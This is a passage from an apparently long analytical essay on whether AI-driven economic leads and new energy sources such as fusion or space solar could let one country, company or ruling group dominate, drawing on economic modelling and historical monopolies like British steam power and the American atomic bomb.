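Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports a gap of roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It warns that such comparisons are incomplete because they test every model in the same simple set-up, without the coding software that developers train their models to use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at practical use, and argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model,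 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let others test. If a ruling group kept its best AI secret, its real lead could be longer than outsiders could measure.

Copying probably helps keep the gap short. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, so a company that sells access to its AI also gives rivals material for imitating it. Even an announcement can help rivals. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce by publishing a graph of how the model's performance improved as it spent more computing power on each answer.

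Chips are harder to copy than models because a rival has to build the factories that make them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Davidson sees this as an early step towards a bloc of democracies outgrowing authoritarian countries, whether or not that is the aim. Despite the restrictions, DeepSeek made R1, which came close to the best American models because the company used its computing power more efficiently. But running AI throughout an economy takes far more chips and electricity than training one good model.

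### When does a lead start to feed itself?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses an economic model to show how a country could keep copying the leader's AI and still fall further behind. In the model, a leading bloc and a following bloc differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Hardware includes the energy supply, so an energy breakthrough in the leading bloc would widen the hardware gap.

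Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but each can also widen the others. Better AI finds more uses, and using it provides experience that improves it. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, a lead grows if:

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

β measures how much wider use improves AI, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's examples both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps close at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side only 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies almost as quickly as in the first example.

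Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. After 20 years, the leader was at least 100 times richer in 39% to 62% of the simulations, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investors responded. The gap closed in about 20% of the simulations. In the rest, it was still growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

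These percentages depend partly on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not the chances of each outcome in the real world. In 96% of the 100-fold cases, an advantage in AI helped to produce a larger one, because better AI sped up AI research by more than copying could offset. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive by assumption in about five-eighths of the simulations. A narrower range could have made dominance much rarer in the results.

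The remaining 4% are closer to the energy scenario, since in nearly all of them the leader won by reinvesting its income in hardware. The short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 14.5 years for such slower routes to a 100-fold gap, compared with about 10 years when AI speeds up its own improvement. The slower routes also leave rivals more time to respond. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then did all it could to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the slower cases but only 12% of the faster ones.

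Sytsma leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can do any human job and does what its owners want. The results are about income, so they do not show whether the richer bloc could conquer the poorer one.

### Would the winners stay together?

If a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, some of its members could then use the same strategy against the others. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control an equal share of world output. Fifty-one of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw these later splits might prefer not to form the first bloc.

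Davidson gives several reasons they might start anyway. People stage coups even though a coup makes it easier for others to overthrow them later. The members of a bloc might use AI to make promises they could not break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives no smaller faction a reason to leave. A single country may not have the problem, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

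But the same problem could arise within a ruling group, even if that group can hold an economy together. Seven of the dozen officials could exclude the other five, and then four of the seven could exclude the other three.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

A company is usually easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others copy its technology. Davidson considers a company that becomes the only one with the most advanced AI, perhaps because it automates its research first and then buys most of the world's AI chips. It would control almost all of the world's intellectual work, most of which AI would do by then, but very little of the world's machinery. Before another company caught up, it would need to build more machinery than the rest of the world has.

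Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its capital doubles every month, it has $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine, which is enough to overtake everyone else.

Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Free energy would not help much, because even at Binder's maximum rate with it, the company would have only about $3 trillion by then. The company would also need to stop its own government from intervening, and the government would have strong reasons to intervene because robot factories can also make weapons.

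Davidson later thought the company's chances were somewhat better. He had assumed that it would start with the first AGI, but its AI might improve greatly before the nine months began and so design robots that multiply faster. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely. An alliance with a head of state could remove the political obstacle, but the company would still need such fast-growing machinery.

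### Claiming the sunlight that misses Earth

Even a 98% share of world output might not last, because a rival five years behind could reach the same limits to growth five years later. Davidson's solution is for the leader to claim new resources, especially the Sun's energy, while it is still ahead.

Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 149.6 million kilometres, so the share of the Sun's light that it receives is:

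(6,371 / (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 0.00000000045

That is slightly less than half a billionth. The Sun's total output is therefore about 2.2 billion times what reaches Earth.

Suppose a country produces 90% of world output and every country claims solar energy in proportion to its output. That country's share is still 90%, but rivals can no longer reduce it by copying. To increase its share, the country would have to claim more than its proportion of the energy, and Davidson doesn't settle whether it could. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the energy, especially if others saw the danger and hurried to claim their own. But it might persuade them to let it take more by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

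Whether the first country takes nearly everything depends on how long its head start is compared with the time its equipment takes to double. For example, a country might launch solar collectors that build more collectors from asteroids and double in number every year. If a rival launches an identical system two years later, the first country will always have four times as many collectors as the rival, and it will own 80% of them when no room is left. If the collectors double every month instead, the first country's will double 24 times before the rival starts, and the rival will end up with less than a ten-millionth of the total.

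Rivals would also have more time to respond if growth were slower. Growing from one gigawatt to the Sun's whole output takes about 58 doublings. At one doubling a year, rivals would have about 58 years to steal the design, negotiate or attack the collectors, but at one a month they would have less than five years. No one has built a machine that can reproduce itself in space, and a shortage of raw materials might stop the growth much earlier. The owner would also have to use most of the energy in space, because sending it to Earth would overheat the planet.

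The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bans countries from appropriating space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it allows every country to use space freely and sets no limit on the number of satellites a country may operate. A country could fill the best orbits around the Sun with collectors without formally claiming any territory. Others could object that this was appropriation by occupation, but no court would automatically have the power to decide the case.

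The treaty also does not settle whether companies can own the materials they mine in space. The United States has allowed this since 2015 and Luxembourg since 2017, on the grounds that owning ore is different from owning the place it came from. A government could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

SpaceX's lead in satellites is a modest example of a first mover's advantage. The company operates most of the working satellites around Earth, largely because its reusable rockets made launches cheaper. Amazon and several Chinese organisations are still building their own networks, so SpaceX's lead has not shut out competitors.

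Solar power from space is at a much earlier stage. In 2023 a California Institute of Technology experiment on a satellite sent power wirelessly to receivers about 30 centimetres away, and the researchers detected its beam on Earth. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, which later ran a language model in orbit. Google planned to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, while data centres on Earth used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, nearly 70 million times as much.

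## Which new energy sources could one group keep to itself?

In space, a group might keep solar energy from its rivals by claiming it first. On Earth, it would have to control something that every user of the new source needs, such as a design, a part, a fuel or a site. This would be harder for some sources than for others.

### What makes a source easy to monopolise

Large plants are easier to monopolise than small ones, because only a government or a very big company can build a one-gigawatt reactor, while a family can own a solar panel. High capital costs also limit the number of owners. Secret know-how shuts rivals out until they discover or steal it, and a scarce part or fuel lets its supplier choose who can buy it. Long building times protect whoever starts first, though they also slow that owner's growth. Reliance on a grid matters mostly for a ruler's control over his own people.

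The fusion entries in this table are rough guesses from companies' plans, since nobody has built a fusion power plant.

| | Fusion | Fission | Solar panels with batteries | Deep geothermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful plant | Tens to hundreds of megawatts | A few megawatts, but usually about a gigawatt | Under a kilowatt | A few megawatts |
| Capital cost | Probably billions of dollars for early plants | Billions for a large plant | Hundreds of dollars upwards | Tens of millions upwards |
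| Know-how | Mostly public, with some company secrets | Mostly public, except for uranium enrichment | Mostly public, with some factory secrets | Largely the same as in oil drilling |
| Scarce parts or fuel | Superconducting tape, tritium, power switches | Enriched uranium | Purified silicon and wafers, mostly from China | Advanced drills, hot rock within reach |
| Building time | Years for early plants | Five to ten years or more | Days for a roof, about a year for a large farm | A few years |
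| Reliance on a grid | High | High | Low for homes, high for industry | High |

Fission know-how is widespread, but the fuel supply is concentrated. Fission plants have supplied grids since the 1950s and produced about 10% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Physics World. About 30 countries run reactors, but far fewer can enrich uranium, and Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. A supplier that stopped deliveries would hurt its customers only slowly, because a typical reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings and its owner can store spare fuel.

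Deep geothermal plants pump water through hot rock several kilometres down. In ordinary ground the temperature rises roughly 25 to 30°C per kilometre, so rock at 300°C lies ten kilometres down or more, which is too deep to drill cheaply. The breakthrough would be a better drill. Its owner could send crews abroad to drill wells without selling the drill, as oil-service companies do with some of their tools. That might protect the design for a while, but foreign governments would control the finished wells.

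### From target gain to affordable electricity

Fusion, the breakthrough people most often imagine, releases energy by joining light atoms. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The New Indian Express reports that one kilogram of this fuel holds nearly 95 gigawatt-hours of energy. To release it, the fuel has to reach 100 to 150 million degrees Celsius.

Target gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that in April 2025 the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules and fusion released 8.6 megajoules, a record target gain of 4.13. Physicists use a similar ratio, called Q, for tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

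Plant-level gain compares the electricity that a whole plant generates with the electricity it uses. For a laser plant, ignoring pumps and cooling, it is roughly:

target gain × laser efficiency × share of heat that becomes electricity

*Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) reports that NIF's lasers draw about 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver, an efficiency of about 1%. NIF's record shot released 4.13 times the energy the lasers delivered (a target gain of 4.13). NIF has no equipment for generating electricity, but if it could turn 40% of the heat into electricity, that shot would return less than 2% of the energy the lasers used (4.13 × 0.01 × 0.4). Breaking even would require a gain of 250. With lasers ten times as efficient, the required gain would fall to 25, and a gain of 100 would let a plant sell three-quarters of the electricity it generated.

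A plant that passes energy break-even may still be too expensive, even if its fuel is free. Suppose a 400-megawatt plant costs $4 billion and has to earn back 10% of that each year. If it runs 90% of the time, the capital adds about 13 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. If repairs halve its running time, the capital adds about 25 cents.

Early fusion plants will probably need frequent repairs. Becker explains that fusing deuterium and tritium releases most of the energy as neutrons, which make the surrounding materials porous and weak. The plant also needs a "blanket" around the fuel to absorb the neutrons and turn their energy into useful heat, and nobody had built a full-scale one when he wrote.

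### Where fusion stands in late 2026

No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed. The National Ignition Facility can repeat ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. The New Indian Express reports that the facility did this for the 11th time in June 2026. Those 11 ignitions took three and a half years, and a power plant of this kind would need about one a second.

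NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the facility's optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA and LLNL Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile Mission* describes a planned upgrade that would raise peak laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Evangelista (2026) writes in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* that the laboratory hopes for fusion yields of 30 megajoules or more. A yield of 30 megajoules would be a target gain of about 12, still far below 250. But NIF exists mainly to support the American nuclear arsenal, and its designers never meant it to be a model for a power plant.

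Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is assembling a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an August post on the company's blog, said SPARC would start operating "in coming months". SPARC is designed to reach a Q (the ratio of fusion power to the power heating the plasma) above 10, and CFS is confident of passing 1, which no tokamak has done. According to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, CFS is targeting late 2026 or early 2027 for a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies much of the heat. Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*, from late October, says only that CFS aims to switch SPARC on within the next year.

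SPARC will have no blanket and will generate no electricity. Becker reports that heat will limit each run to about 30 seconds, so even a high Q would not show that a similar machine could run all day. CFS plans to follow SPARC with a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia. In *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, Volny expects the plant to supply electricity in the first half of the 2030s.

In 2023 Helion, a company in Washington State, agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028. Its machine compresses plasma with magnets, then recovers electricity directly as the plasma expands and pushes back on the magnetic field. Nuclear News' *Fusion roundup* (2026) reports that Helion's Polaris prototype reached 150 million degrees and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium. But Helion had promised to demonstrate net electricity by 2024 and missed that date.

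Neuhauser (2026) reported in September, in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, that the company was hedging on its timeline. The science journalist Alex Pasternack says Helion's target for supplying the grid is 2029. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion still raised another $35 million, bringing its latest funding round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

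China's programme depends more on the state. In June 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences finished testing a 582-tonne superconducting magnet for a future reactor, which its developers call the largest of its kind. In 2025 China's EAST tokamak held a plasma for 1,066 seconds and France's WEST held one for 1,337 seconds. Both experiments showed progress in controlling plasma, but neither machine produced net energy. China, the United States, Russia, the European Union and three other partners are also building ITER, a much larger tokamak in France. The goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, with deuterium and tritium fuel planned for use starting in 2039. ITER will not generate electricity.

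Private investors expect faster results. Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, which draws on a trade association survey of 56 companies. Of these companies, 71% expect a fusion plant to supply a grid by the 2030s. Their schedules leave no room for a long delay after startup, but Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines have historically taken 10 to 15 years after starting up to get near their best performance.

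### What could one owner control?

A group that wanted to monopolise fusion might begin by controlling the supply of superconducting tape for magnets. CFS has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of it from Fujikura, a Japanese company that is expanding its factories to make the tape. An order that large could delay deliveries to rivals. Hephaestus, a company developing a different superconductor, argues that production of existing tape is slow and too concentrated in politically risky regions. Hephaestus has a commercial interest in making that argument, but World Nuclear News' *Fusion supply chain spend up, but challenges remain* also lists access to specialist materials and fuel systems among the industry's continuing concerns.

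Helion depends on foreign suppliers for a different part, semiconductor switches that can handle very large bursts of current. The company says only manufacturers outside the United States now make suitable ones, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*.

Tritium is scarcer. A one-gigawatt fusion plant would use about 250 kilograms of fuel a year, including about 150 kilograms of tritium. The world's civilian stock is roughly 25 kilograms, mostly from Canadian fission reactors, so it would last one such plant two months. Fusion plants will therefore have to make their own tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons.

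The owner of the first working plants could refuse to sell its surplus tritium, but the tritium supply would also limit how fast the owner could expand. Suppose each plant makes 5% more tritium than it burns, a surplus of 7.5 kilograms a year, and a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start. The number of plants could then double about every five and a half months at best, even if robots could build them faster. Rivals could get starting stock from fission reactors, which several nuclear-armed states use to make tritium for their weapons.

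Patents would help a group earn money from fusion but would not keep it secret, because an inventor normally has to publish the invention to get a patent. A patent also applies only in the country that grants it, and a hostile government could ignore it. The United States can order inventors to keep their applications secret, and thousands of such orders are in force. It also classified much of its research on laser-fusion targets until the 1990s because of the overlap with hydrogen bombs. A government could classify fusion research again, especially if the breakthrough resembled the laser-driven National Ignition Facility (NIF) more than a tokamak.

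Much of the physics of fusion power is public for now. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on its planned power plant. General Fusion (2026), a Canadian company, posted its latest results in a paper written with the British national fusion laboratory. But Helion has published so little that no expert Becker approached would comment on whether its design was plausible. Published physics also leaves out methods that a company can keep to itself, such as how to make thousands of magnets without defects.

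The variety of designs is a bigger obstacle to a monopoly. According to World Nuclear News, 48% of the companies in the survey use magnetic confinement, 21% use inertial confinement as NIF does, and 14% combine the two. General Fusion's design compresses plasma with a metal wall and needs neither superconducting magnets nor powerful lasers, so a group that controlled all the magnet tape could not stop it. But if only one design turned out to produce cheap electricity, the others would give rivals little protection.

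### Who would own the first success?

Several people who run or finance AI companies also have a stake in fusion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, owns about a third of Helion, according to Realtid's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*. SoftBank has invested in both OpenAI and Helion. Google has agreed to buy power from Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), and its venture-capital arm has backed Inertia, a laser-fusion company. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, describes a planned merger, valued at about $6 billion, between Donald Trump's media company and the fusion company TAE.

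Altman left Helion's board in 2026 so that OpenAI and Helion could discuss a partnership. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, the deal under discussion would guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output, or 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. If 5 gigawatts is 12.5% of the total, Helion would need 40 gigawatts running by 2030. It has not yet completed a plant of the 50-megawatt size it has promised Microsoft, and it would need 800 of them to reach that total.

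Altman had also proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reports that Helion was behind schedule and running short of cash at the time. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted the plan was viable. Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decisions about Helion. In June, investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, less than half the proposed valuation.

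These links could give one AI company early access to fusion power, or make its leader very rich, but they fall far short of exclusive control. Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder that also sells its own AI, has the first claim on Helion's electricity, and Google backs competing designs. If Helion succeeded, OpenAI's rivals could buy power from another supplier once a competing design worked.

Governments have stronger means of control than shareholders do. The American government can forbid exports, or take over a factory in an emergency, without owning any shares. In October 2026 it signed preliminary agreements to take stakes in Helion and CFS, but its $175 million stake in Helion would carry no votes and, at the June valuation, amount to about 1% of the company. According to Enlit, 28 of the 56 companies in the survey are American, including all five that have raised over $1 billion. An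 American president who wanted to control private fusion could therefore use these powers on most of the leading companies, although the Chinese programme would continue.

### Do large power plants favour central control?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner considered two ways a technology might favour a particular kind of politics. It might need a certain form of authority to work at all. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command for as long as it exists. Or it might only be more compatible with some political arrangements than others, as supporters of solar power claimed when they called it more democratic than coal or nuclear power.

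Winner also asked whether the authority needed inside a plant has to spread to the society around it. A nuclear reactor needs strict discipline in its control room, but a country with reactors can still elect its government. Plutonium worried him more, because a state guarding material that could be used in bombs would have reasons to watch and search its citizens.

The physicist Amory Lovins had made a related argument in *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976). He contrasted a "hard path" of large coal and nuclear plants with a "soft path" of efficient energy use and smaller renewable sources, matched to what people needed. He argued that the hard path would make people depend on distant experts they could not control and would let a few people interrupt everyone's supply. He also argued that protecting nuclear materials would restrict some civil liberties. In a 1977 interview he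 said that discovering a clean, cheap and abundant source of energy would be little short of disastrous because of what people would do with it.

France counts against the claim that fission requires authoritarian rule, since it gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and is a democracy. But its government launched the main building programme in 1974 with little parliamentary debate, which fits the weaker claim that large plants suit centralized decision-making. China has more solar capacity than any other country and remains a one-party state. Both countries had their political systems before they built these plants, so neither shows how much an energy source would help a government trying to change its country's system.

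The size of a plant doesn't determine who owns it either. When the Middelgrunden offshore wind farm near Copenhagen opened, a cooperative with more than 8,000 members owned half of it. One company or government could also control a million small batteries through their software. AI could replace Lovins's distant experts if it could manage every battery in the country. A ruling group would still find large fusion plants convenient, since it could guard a few hundred sites more easily than millions of roofs.

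### Does cheap solar power spread control?

Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, when its whole grid had a capacity of less than 50 gigawatts. Households, farms and factories bought many of them to escape expensive and unreliable grid power, and they did not need the government to build anything for them. To keep these buyers dependent on the grid, the government would have had to tax or ban the panels, or otherwise deter people from installing them.

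Rooftop solar could help people hold out against a ruler who cut off their power, but it would not give them the industrial or military strength to compete with him. A five-kilowatt roof system in a sunny country produces a little under one kilowatt on average, enough for a household that uses its appliances carefully. A 100-megawatt data centre would need the output of more than 100,000 such roofs.

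Nearly all of Pakistan's panels came from China, which has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making them. Stopping panel exports would do less immediate damage than stopping gas exports, because existing panels keep working, while a gas-fired plant stops when its fuel runs out. If panels last 25 years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that could buy no more would lose about 4% of them a year.

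A Chinese embargo on solar panels would matter much more during an industrial explosion, because a country that could not get new panels would stop growing its solar supply, even if its existing panels kept working. India and the United States already make panels and could expand, but they would first have to build more factories for the purified silicon and wafers that go into them. China has also proposed restricting exports of some wafer-making technology. Its dominance could therefore delay the rivals of a group that controlled the country, although the basic science of solar cells has been public for decades.

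Solar panels that connect to the internet can also be shut off remotely. Their inverters, which convert the panels' output into the kind of current that homes use, often accept software updates from the manufacturer. In November 2024, during a commercial dispute, remote commands disabled a Chinese manufacturer's inverters in the United States and other countries. Owners can avoid this risk by choosing equipment that works offline, as long as someone still sells it.

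### A secret breakthrough by AI

If AI working for the dozen officials designed a better fusion plant, and no human scientist knew enough to leak the idea, the AI would still have to test it. Tammy Ma, a leading scientist at NIF, told Becker that the science of fusion was not yet solved, and that even NIF did not achieve ignition every time. Better simulations could reduce the number of failed experiments, but the AI would still need to expose materials to neutrons for a long time to see how they wear out.

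The officials could probably hide a prototype. Polaris is 19 metres long and would fit inside an ordinary warehouse. A larger facility is harder to hide, even when no one announces it. In January 2025 analysts used satellite pictures to identify what appeared to be a laser-fusion centre in the Chinese city of Mianyang, with a central hall about 50% larger than NIF's. They recognised the layout but could not tell how well the lasers worked.

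Building enough plants to change the balance of power would leave many more clues. A plant that generates one gigawatt of electricity from 2.5 gigawatts of heat has to get rid of the other 1.5 gigawatts, and satellites can detect the warm cooling water. Purchases of magnet tape or special switches would alert suppliers. The officials could make these parts in their own country, but then they would need extra factories, which outsiders might also notice.

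If the officials started with a one-gigawatt plant and doubled the number of plants every six months, they would take about four and a half years to reach 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. If foreign governments noticed when there were ten plants, after about 20 months, they would still have nearly three years before the officials reached 500 gigawatts. Those governments would not know the design, but would know that one existed and roughly how large the machines were. They could then concentrate their own AI on fusion instead of dividing its effort among many possible energy sources.

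Three years might be enough for a rival that had equally good AI and could quickly switch its factories to new products, but far too little for one with much worse AI. In that case, the officials' lead in AI would protect the energy source better than secrecy would.

Other breakthroughs would leave different clues. A new deep-geothermal drill could work on an existing oilfield, where another drilling rig would attract little attention. Very cheap solar panels could come from an ordinary-looking factory, but they would have to cover large areas of land to produce much power. Fusion plants could pass as gas-fired power stations until someone noticed that they had no gas pipeline.

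## How long did earlier monopolies on energy and weapons last?

Governments and companies have often tried to keep an energy source or a weapon to themselves. Britain tried with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, the United States with the atomic bomb, and the Standard Oil Company with refined oil. None of them had AI, and all three eventually lost their monopolies.

### Britain's coal and steam

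Britain was far ahead of other countries in mining and using coal, but it never had a true monopoly, because others had coalfields too. In the mid-nineteenth century it had about 2% of the world's people and produced roughly half of the world's coal and iron. British ironworks also used better methods, and were perhaps 35 years ahead of French ones when the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud visited South Wales in 1817.

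Parliament had been trying to protect British techniques since 1696, when it banned the export of machines for knitting stockings. In 1719 it outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers, after the financier John Law took 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to France. Later Acts covered the tools of the textile, metal, glass, pottery and paper trades. An artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

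The steam engine largely escaped these bans. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in England in 1712, and ten years later a British engineer had one pumping water out of a mine in what is now Slovakia. The Board of Trade, the government department in charge of the restrictions, let the firm of Boulton and Watt export engines during the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. But the Continent took about another century to build an industrial economy around steam, because early engines burned a lot of coal and needed skilled mechanics to build and repair them.

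Those mechanics emigrated despite the law. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800. John Holker, a Lancashire textile worker who had fled to France after fighting for the Jacobites, smuggled workers and machinery out of his home county. He became a senior adviser to the French government, which made him a nobleman. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines from memory. William Cockerill, another Lancashire mechanic, began making textile machinery in what is now Belgium in 1799.

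Smugglers took the machines out in pieces. In Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Earl of Dalhousie describes a witness who claimed he could have exported Edinburgh Castle this way. Customs officers could seize parts of a machine, but hardly anyone wanted an incomplete one, so the original owners sometimes bought the parts back cheaply and exported them. The trade was regular enough to have known insurance rates. Charles Babbage's *On the Effect of Taxes and of Legal Restrictions upon Manufactures*, a chapter of his 1832 book on machinery, put the cost of insuring a smuggled machine at 30 to 40% of its value, with a discount for larger quantities.

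From 1824, Parliament let artisans emigrate freely. It kept the ban on exporting machinery, but the Board of Trade could grant exceptions, and between 1825 and 1843 the Board refused only about a tenth of 2,098 applications. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used the Board's records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

William Gladstone, then head of the Board, asked Parliament in August 1843 to repeal what remained of the ban on exporting machinery. According to Hansard, he estimated that foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggling had once paid 50% more for machinery than British manufacturers, but only 20 to 30% more after Belgium started making its own machines. He expected free exports to lower foreigners' costs by half a per cent at most, because machinery was such a small part of the cost of cloth. The ban was also sending customers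 to Belgium, whose exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, which was an unusually good year. British machine-makers wanted those orders, and Parliament ended the ban that month.

The lead still helped Britain gain an empire. Its steam gunboats could travel up Chinese rivers against the wind and current, which helped it win the First Opium War of 1839–42. At its largest, after the First World War, the empire contained about a quarter of the world's land and people. Coal and steam don't explain all of this, since the East India Company had conquered much of India before steam power mattered there. Britain also could not use its lead to hold back other industrial countries. The United States passed it in steel production in the 1880s and Germany in the 1890s, but the empire went on growing for another generation.

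### The American bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Its stockpile remained small for most of the monopoly. Figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified give these totals:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Other accounts give higher numbers than the declassified figures. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 32 weapons for 1947 and 235 for 1949, while Vaynman and Williams (2005) give 200 for 1949. Even the declassified figures may overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. Early in 1947 it probably had the parts for seven bombs, and none had been assembled.

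The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and made atomic information secret from the moment anyone produced it. This secrecy covered power production as well as weapons, according to an official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Act also stopped the government from sharing information with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Abroad, American officials tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up.

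*Security Classification of Information* quotes a committee Groves had appointed, which was less confident in secrecy than he was and did not believe that hiding scientific information could add to American security in the long term. Much of the physics was already public, and in August 1945 the government had published a general account of how it made the bomb.

The Soviet Union also had spies inside the project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, each passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Both acted out of political conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped them. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American design, and its test on 29 August 1949 ended the monopoly after four years and six weeks. Three weeks later, the CIA's analysts did not yet know about the test and still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet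 bomb.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. Perfect secrecy would therefore have lengthened the American monopoly by only two or three years. Soviet scientists still needed uranium, reactors and factories, which the government supplied at enormous cost, partly with prison labour. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which secrecy could not have hidden.

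### The offer to give it up

While it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States proposed to end it by agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants. Countries could keep safer uses, such as medical research. If a government seized a mine or plant, the others would see it and have time to respond. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

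The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want to admit inspectors before then. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed, and the talks had largely failed by the end of the year.

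*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical plans of this kind can attract broad support, though some supporters may be half-hearted or cynical. Many American officials backed the plan expecting Stalin to refuse it.

Lilienthal later thought the approach had been misguided. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, he also concluded that atomic energy had not turned out as he and other experts had expected in the 1940s. Many people had hoped for electricity so cheap that it would transform the world economy, and a few had proposed atomic cars and aircraft. Nuclear power ended up costing about as much as power from other large plants. Even if the American monopoly on atomic power had lasted another 20 years, it would have earned the country much less than these experts had imagined.

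### Why the United States did not use the bomb to rule

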